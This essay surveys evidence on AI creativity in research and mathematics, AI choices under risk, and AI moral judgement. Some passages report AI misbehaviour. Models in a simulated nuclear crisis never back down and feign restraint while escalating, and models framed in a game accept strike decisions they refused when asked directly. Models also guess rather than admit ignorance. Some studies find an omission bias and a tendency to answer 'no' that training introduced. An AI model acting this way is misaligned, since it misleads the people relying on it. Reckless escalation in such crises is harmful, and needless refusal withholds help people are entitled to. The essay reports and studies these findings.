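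In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of having a new idea. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploration finds something new within accepted rules, such as an untried chess opening. Transformation changes the rules to allow ideas they had excluded. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found other consistent geometries. Critics who say that AI "only recombines" are therefore describing one kind of creativity, which people rely on too.

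### Blind ratings of research ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote new research ideas, and others reviewed ideas without knowing whether an expert or a language model had produced them. For each topic, the AI system looked up earlier papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers judged the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

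This was an early success for AI, but a proposal can sound original and still fail. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how far the average scores moved between the proposal and the finished project:

| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for expert ideas |
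|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers rated the AI's ideas higher than the human ideas on effectiveness as proposals (6.00 to 4.83), but lower after the ideas had been tested (4.13 to 4.78). The final difference is small enough to be chance. However, scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings, and by too much to be chance. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the experiments will turn out, and here they were too optimistic about the AI's ideas. Blind ratings of untested ideas are therefore weak evidence of useful originality.

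The ideas came from a 2024 model, but newer models have a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that researchers in four fields published in 2026. As a group, the proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

An AI proposal that doesn't match later human work isn't necessarily bad, since a truly original proposal would match nothing. However, *IdeaTaste* also had experts compare proposals and papers blind, and the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. The comparison somewhat favours people, because published papers were selected from many human ideas, most of which failed or were never pursued, while the AI proposals had gone through no such selection.

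### More creative and more alike

In one of the simpler tests psychologists use for creativity, people name ten words that are as unrelated in meaning as possible, and a program scores how far apart the words are. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people on this test. The best models scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher, on average, than every model. The models were already old when the comparison appeared. The test also measures only how widely someone's associations range, which is a small part of having a good idea.

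AI can also change what people create. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone.

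Similarity can do serious harm to a research field, even when it does little to an individual writer. Suppose ten laboratories each try a different approach, and each approach has an independent 10 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65 percent. If all ten follow the same advice and try the same approach, the chance is only about 10 percent, even if that approach is slightly better than average. The system that Si and colleagues built also had this problem, since only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated for a topic were distinct.

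### Three problems that people had not solved

Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test of novelty than ratings, because an AI cannot have memorised a solution that no one has found, and a proof's validity does not depend on how original it sounds.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He knew of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found one that does. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that people substantially improved the result within weeks.

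Most mathematicians had assumed that Erdős was right, so few had looked for a counterexample, and the route to one was long and tedious. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says AI can try all the known methods and keep going longer than people "without getting overwhelmed". The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, says the model used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but that no human should get credit for the solution.

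The second problem compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both calculations take every way of picking one number from each row without using a column twice, multiply the numbers picked, and add up the products. The only difference is that the determinant gives some products a minus sign.

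A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that no comparable shortcut is known for the permanent, and that even with the best known method, the work keeps doubling as the table grows. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could avoid this kind of growth, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP.

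Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge said that the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find, would still need new methods.

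The third problem, the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1 divided by the natural logarithm of x. Adding these probabilities up to n gives an estimate of the number of primes up to n. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number differs from this estimate by little more than the square root of n. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of 129, which is well below the square root of a million, 1,000.

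OpenAI's models proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, rechecked the whole proof with two independent programs and found no errors.

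Alpöge's method adapts an old argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler number system in which a counterpart of the hypothesis holds. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by finding a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no ordinary derivative. Alpöge says that he saw which simpler case to imitate and that Claude suggested a substitute for the repetition. The substitute is a chain of known operations called theta lifts, with √X links for the primes up to X, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million.

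### Who had the ideas?

The three results involved different amounts of human help, so they support different conclusions. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and Quanta Magazine says the Riemann proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

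In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which no expert had expected. He thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. But an expert and an AI produced the Riemann proof together, so VP ≠ VNP is better evidence of what AI can do alone, although it is less famous.

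People were also still trying to prove the hypothesis. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil published a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). The mathematician Brian Conrad had studied the draft for months and thought it looked good. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the 940-page draft within hours.

### Combining ideas across all of mathematics

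Mathematicians who have studied these proofs mostly describe them as combinations of known ideas. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques OpenAI's models used in October, called the proof of the weaker Riemann result "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Experts had expected such a proof to need new concepts. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao describes a smaller case. Everyone who had worked on the problem started with the same standard moves, but ChatGPT used a formula from related areas, where it was well known, that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. The raw proof was poor, and an expert had to work out what it meant.

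In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely such proofs range by sorting the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spread over 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields. It ranked first on both measures, ahead of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and three human proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The exact figures mean little because a program did the sorting, mostly from file names, but they are consistent with the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's statement that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

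Zador compares the method to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than he could. Every proof is a path from the axioms, and he thinks an AI trained on the literature of every field can search all of them at once. The work does resemble Deep Blue's search in scale. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed in an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis and used 60 agents to check them.

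But brute force cannot be the whole explanation. If an argument has 100 steps and ten plausible options at each, there are $10^{100}$ possible arguments, far too many for any computer to try. The model must be good at picking out promising steps, an ability mathematicians would call insight in a colleague.

Zador also reports that in March Tao had expected a proof to depend on either a new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. As far as anyone can tell, Claude and Alpöge needed only such a link. In Boden's terms, the discoveries of 2026 are mostly combination and exploration, and so is most good human mathematics. Gur's comment about VP ≠ VNP suggests that this result comes closest to transformation, but a powerful technique may still work within the existing rules.

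It is too early to say that the Riemann proof contains no new concept, because nobody has understood all of its 17 million lines. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The experts Quanta Magazine consulted could not make sense of Alpöge's outline. Rubinstein and several AI models have written a 265-page guide, which so far reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements but does not yet explain their proofs.

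De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the AI proofs don't count. They are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a statement is true. But changing the definition of "proof" doesn't change what the machine can do, and a system that reaches true conclusions experts cannot follow gives little reassurance that human intellect remains ahead.

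Machines can also benefit from not sharing human expectations. Quanta Magazine describes an AI system that constructed a mathematical object although an influential 1996 paper said it could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. People had good reason to trust it, and that trust had probably discouraged them from looking for such an object.

### A disputed discovery in biology

Originality is harder to establish outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished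 work his team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic told The New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If so, the agents may have independently found what the Copenhagen team already knew. Boden distinguished ideas new to whoever has them from ideas new in history. Independent rediscovery, which is common among scientists, is creative in the first sense. Outsiders would need the full record of the agents' instructions to know who had the idea of looking there. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, so the discovery's importance was also unclear.

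### Choosing what to work on

People chose every mathematical problem described here, in some cases more than a century before a machine solved it. A famous open problem has a precise statement and a test for success, and generations of mathematicians have judged that an answer would be valuable. Most research starts with none of these. Researchers call the ability to tell which questions are worth the effort "taste".

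Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this ability in *TASTE* by giving models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would score at least that high about 4 percent of the time, and several models were tested, so even the best model's small advantage over guessing is uncertain. Wang (2026) reran the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found that two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it. With so few pairs, the differences between models could be luck, but nothing in the results suggests that taste has improved along with mathematical ability.

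The difference probably has to do with training. A developer can automatically reward a model for a valid proof, but nobody can score a research direction until someone has followed it, which may take years. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models focus on technical correctness and address novelty less than expert reviews do. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists a possible remedy that Si and colleagues left for later work, feeding the results of finished experiments back into the next round of ideas. If AI makes experiments cheap enough to run in large numbers, developers could train a model's research taste in much the same way as they train its ability to write proofs.

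Where ideas can be tested quickly, an AI can also succeed despite poor judgment about which ones are promising. If one expert idea in 10 works and one AI idea in 100, the AI has to try ten times as many to get the same number of successes. That is easy when each trial means running a short program, but impossible when it means a ten-year study of patients. An AI can also find something useful while failing at its task. The failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis produced a new result about a related question, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. Claude offered to write up the result, but someone still had to recognize that it mattered.

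The mathematician Henry Cohn doubts that people could choose the questions and leave the answers to machines. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that nobody can work out what they need to know without understanding the subject. If he is right, people who rely on proofs they cannot follow will gradually get worse at choosing questions, where they are still ahead of machines.

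For now, the need for human taste slows any feedback loop in which AI improves AI. This need protects much less against misuse or a badly chosen goal. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers already has a well-defined problem with an easy test for success, and AI has been most inventive on problems of that kind.

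## Risk: how AI and people choose under uncertainty

Even a fast, inventive machine often has to act without knowing how things will turn out. "Risk" can mean how the machine chooses between uncertain outcomes, and experimenters can measure those choices. It can also mean whether the machine has anything to lose, as a person betting their rent money does.

### Expected value and loss aversion

The expected value of a gamble is the average result of playing it many times. Suppose a gambler wins $150 if a coin lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails. The expected value is half of $150 minus half of $100, a gain of $25, so a gambler who cared only about the average would play.

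Many people refuse bets like this. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained such choices in 1979 with prospect theory, according to which people judge results as gains or losses from where they stand and give more weight to losses. In simplified form, a gamble is worth

$$V = p\,G - \lambda\,(1-p)\,L$$

where p is the probability of winning, G the gain, L the loss, and λ (lambda) the extra weight on losses. Kahneman and Tversky's standard estimate of λ is 2.25. The coin toss is then worth 75 − 112.5 = −37.5, and the person refuses it. Only someone with a λ below 1.5 would play.

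People also overweight small probabilities. In a later version of the theory, a typical person treats a 1 percent chance of a prize as if it were about 5.5 percent, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets.

Departing from expected value isn't always a mistake. A gamble that doubles someone's savings 60 percent of the time and otherwise wipes them out raises the savings by 20 percent on average. But anyone who took it ten times in a row would have a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left.

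### The same gambles for people and models

In an early test in 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 problems from psychology experiments. It made reasonable choices between gambles described in words, but small changes to the wording of a problem could make its answers badly wrong.

Newer models differ according to how developers trained them. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between pairs of gambles. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether the amounts were gains or losses. Some versions stated the odds, while others listed past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. The researchers then compared all the choices with those of an imaginary player who always picks the gamble with the higher expected value.

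The choices of leading models trained for mathematical reasoning closely matched those of a player who always maximizes expected value, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Leading chat models had correlations below 0.5. People's correlation was only 0.14, probably because the experimenters picked gambles on which people tend to ignore expected value. The chat models didn't resemble people much either, since no leading model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. Reordering the options or presenting gains as losses also changed the chat models' choices far more than it changed people's.

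When the models were shown past results instead of stated odds, the choices of every leading model moved away from expected value, by a lot for the chat models and mostly by a little for the reasoning models. This matters because real decisions rarely come with stated odds. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it is better evidence of how easily wording sways a model than of a model's general attitude to risk.

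Models also seem less averse to losses than people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated λ at 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models, compared with about 2 for people. Only a model near the top of that range would refuse the coin toss, and by a small margin.

Results from other experiments are less consistent. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that prospect theory often predicted models' choices, but that much of the variation depended on the scenario. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models. Both were more cautious than the people surveyed, and their answers matched people's less well in Chinese than in English. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that some models avoided risk more than people did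 and others sought it. All of them treated unlikely events as even less likely than they were, the opposite of what prospect theory describes in people.

AI therefore has no single attitude to risk that can be compared with the human one. A safety engineer would worry more about a model's tendency to discount unlikely events than about its average willingness to take risks, because the worst accidents are usually unlikely. A company that tests a model on bets about money can't assume that the model will be equally careful with doses of medicine.

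### A model trained on human choices

Training can also make a model behave more like people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including gambles. In almost every experiment, the resulting model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did.

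*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues see this match as a sign that the model works somewhat like human thinking, and as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism behind it, and would probably fit any data with regular patterns, human or not. That is a serious objection to Centaur as psychology, but Centaur is still good evidence that developers can train an attitude to risk into a model, and could give it human caution, human biases, or neither.

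### Simulated crises

Small bets may reveal little about decisions in which millions of lives are at stake. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a list of actions ranging from total surrender to nuclear launch, and they could signal restraint while preparing to escalate. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Since no people played, the tournament can't show whether human leaders would have been more restrained.

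In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues put national security experts and older models through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on much of the broad response, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly.

The language of a question may also affect what a model chooses. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026), nine models played a country competing with a neighbour for a resource called oranium. They chose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch that would destroy the neighbour and win the game). The experimenters kept the earlier moves the same and changed only the language. People also choose somewhat differently in a foreign language, but a government would probably not want its advice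 on nuclear weapons to depend on the language of the question.

Several models in the experiment refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part once the question became a move in an academic game. A refusal in one setting is therefore weak evidence of restraint in another. However, both models and human players may be more reckless when they can tell that nobody will die.

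### When a guess is worth making

Answering a question without being sure of the answer is also a gamble. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and "I don't know" scores 0. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is

$$c - k\,(1 - c)$$

This is above zero only when c is greater than k/(1 + k). If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, answering is worthwhile only above 75 percent confidence. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold rises to 90 percent. With no penalty, any guess is worth making.

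In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers and the confidence threshold in each test's instructions, so that a model can decide whether to answer.

Models have some of the self-knowledge this requires. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, when it set its own threshold, declined to answer mainly when its confidence was below about 39 percent. With a three-point penalty, answering at 40 percent confidence loses 1.4 points on average. Gemma adjusted when the experimenters gave it a threshold, but gave too little weight to its own confidence.

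### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without searching the web, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined to answer.

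In autumn 2026 this rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The table also includes Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some entries are approximate because they combine the firm's rounded figures. The last column shows what each model would have scored per 100 questions with a three-point penalty for every wrong answer.

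| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | Score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 43 |

Opus 5.5 has more knowledge than Argon but scores far lower under this three-point penalty. Fable 5.2 guesses at least as readily as Opus when it lacks the answer, but it lacks the answer less often, so its score is level with those of the cautious Gemini models. The instructions didn't mention the penalty, and the models might have answered differently if they had.

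A high guessing rate doesn't prove that a model takes bad gambles. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of each of 80 answers, its confidence is accurate, and it declines the other 20 questions. It follows the 75 percent rule perfectly. It gets 64 answers right and 16 wrong, so its guessing rate is 16 out of 36, or 44 percent. Of the questions Opus got either right or wrong, it got about 79 percent right, slightly above the threshold, though that average could include many answers it had little confidence in. Some wrong answers also aren't guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model can confidently repeat a common human misconception.

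The hallucination rate also depends on the test. OpenAI's launch announcement in September listed a rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and the company changed the figure to 2 percent the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The same model's rate was 50 percent on Artificial Analysis's test.

### Do training rewards explain the spread?

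Some of a model's false answers come from its basic training on text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can make errors even if its training text contains none, because it cannot infer arbitrary facts from a pattern. They expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but developers judge models largely by benchmarks that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

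These pressures affect every developer, so they are a better explanation for why models guess than for why one model's rate is fifteen times another's. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more but did not consistently guess less.

The most likely explanation is that companies reward different things in training. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88 percent in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*. Less than a year later, Argon's rate was 4 percent. Artificial Analysis changed its questions in between, but that is unlikely to account for such a large drop. Outsiders can't confirm that training is the cause without details of how the companies train their models.

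Companies now have more reason to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on this test 10 percent of the firm's overall index and avoidance of guessing another 5 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's higher index score partly to fewer false answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says such answers are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. Yet the rate of such answers from the company's flagship rose from 50 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra, so knowing the cause has not been enough to solve the problem.

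### Can something with nothing to lose take a risk?

One objection to all these comparisons is that a machine doesn't take risks in the human sense. Someone who bets the rent may end up homeless, and a general who escalates a war may die in it. A language model that answers wrongly loses no money or reputation. Kalai and colleagues similarly write that people learn to express uncertainty in the "school of hard knocks", while models are always taking a test.

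The objection doesn't invalidate the experiments, though it may be right about what the word "risk" means. Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory largely on choices about imaginary money, so the participants had nothing to lose either. Choices without real stakes can reveal an attitude to risk, though real stakes might change that attitude.

The objection is also no comfort to anyone who relies on the machine. A fund manager who bets other people's savings exposes them to the loss whether or not she shares it. Contracts often make managers share losses because people tend to be less careful with other people's money. A court can fine the company behind a model, but not the model itself. Penalties in training can imitate some of the lessons people learn from their mistakes, but only for the kinds of mistake developers thought to penalise.

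A machine with a lasting goal, such as Omohundro's chess robot, has something to lose. That could make it careful about risks to its goal, but not necessarily about risks to the people around it.

Running many copies of one AI model increases the harm that a single flaw can do to other people. If 1,000 human advisers each have an independent 1 percent chance of making a disastrous mistake, about ten of them will probably make one. If 1,000 copies of a model share a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of causing such a mistake, most likely none of them will fail, but there is a 1 percent chance that they all will. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, so a decision-maker that considered only that number would treat them as equal. For a hospital system or a power grid, a thousand failures at once could be far worse than ten failures that people can repair one at a time.

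## Morality: whether AI can match or exceed human moral judgement

Some researchers already rank machines above people on morality. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, says language models have "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations" because they have learned from far more books and experiences than any person could, as Falk reports in *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*

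The evidence for claims that AI can match or exceed human moral judgement comes mostly from people's ratings of written advice and from invented dilemmas. Giving good moral verdicts is different from giving them for good reasons or acting on them. A student can copy the right answer from a friend without understanding it, and an embezzler may know why stealing is wrong and still steal.

### Blind ratings of moral advice

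In a moral Turing test, people try to tell a machine's moral answers from a person's. A machine could fail by answering too well, so in the comparative version people judge only whose answers are better.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran both versions and analysed answers from 286 American adults. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers that 68 students in an introductory philosophy course had given to the same question.

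Before they knew a machine was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including intelligence, fairness, trustworthiness and virtue. They saw no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. On average, they agreed with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. Once they knew a machine had written half of the passages, 80 percent of participants correctly identified its passage in more than half of the pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test but passed the comparative one.

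Many participants said they recognized the machine's passages by their word choice and length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, and the students' averaged 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, argues that style also explains why people preferred GPT-4's passages.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times' advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American to be skeptical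 of such results because the column's questions are so difficult.

### Why approval is weak evidence

Raters can prefer wrong advice. If 70 out of 100 raters hold a mistaken view, an adviser who repeats it will beat one who is right, 70 votes to 30. In a society where most people approved of slavery, a blind rating study would probably have favoured advice that defended it.

People's ratings of moral advice are more trustworthy on questions that nearly everyone judges well, such as whether armed robbery is wrong. But on those questions the human and the chatbot usually reach the same verdict, so raters are mostly comparing how well each explains it. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot's success in a rating study may show only that this training worked.

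A model can agree with human moral judgements and still be wrong, and the extent of that agreement is easy to overestimate. In Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two older OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the average human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse, and good acts as better, than people did. This exaggeration hardly lowers the correlation because the situations stay in nearly the same order.

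### A bias towards inaction and towards "no"

Researchers can find some faults in moral judgement without knowing the right answers, by asking the same question in different ways. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 this way in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first of four studies, they compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 problems. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

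The models were more altruistic than the people. They also had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for inaction even when acting would do more good. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

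A second study, with 474 people, found a bias towards answering "no". A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay on the call instead, even though the two answers contradict each other. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from the online forum Reddit. Rewording the question this way changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

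The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had trained further as a chatbot had both biases. The version with only basic training on text had neither, nor did Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on human choices. So the training meant to make the model behave well probably introduced the biases. Maier told Dolan that developers cannot find such faults just by asking people how much they like the answers.

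### How stable are newer models?

The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are now old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 established dilemmas. The method separates a model's view from the effect of the question:

$$z = p_1 + p_2 - 1, \qquad b = p_1 - p_2$$

- p₁ is the probability that the model endorses a course of action when endorsing it means answering "yes".
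- p₂ is the same probability when endorsing it means answering "no".
- z is the model's view, from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour).
- b is the pull of the question, from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

Suppose a model answers "yes" 30 percent of the time when asked whether it approves of a plan, and also 30 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes the plan. Then p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.7, so z is 0 and b is −0.4. The model has no view on the plan but a strong tendency to answer "no". A model that endorsed the plan 90 percent of the time under both questions would have a z of 0.8 and a b of 0.

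This kind of bias can come from the word "no" itself or from its place in the list of options. Huang separated these two causes by reversing the order of the options. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B revealed another bias, towards the option that affirms the question, regardless of its label or position. The table gives results for three models with reasoning turned off.

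| Model | Total pull in yes-or-no questions | Part due to the word | Pull towards affirming, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

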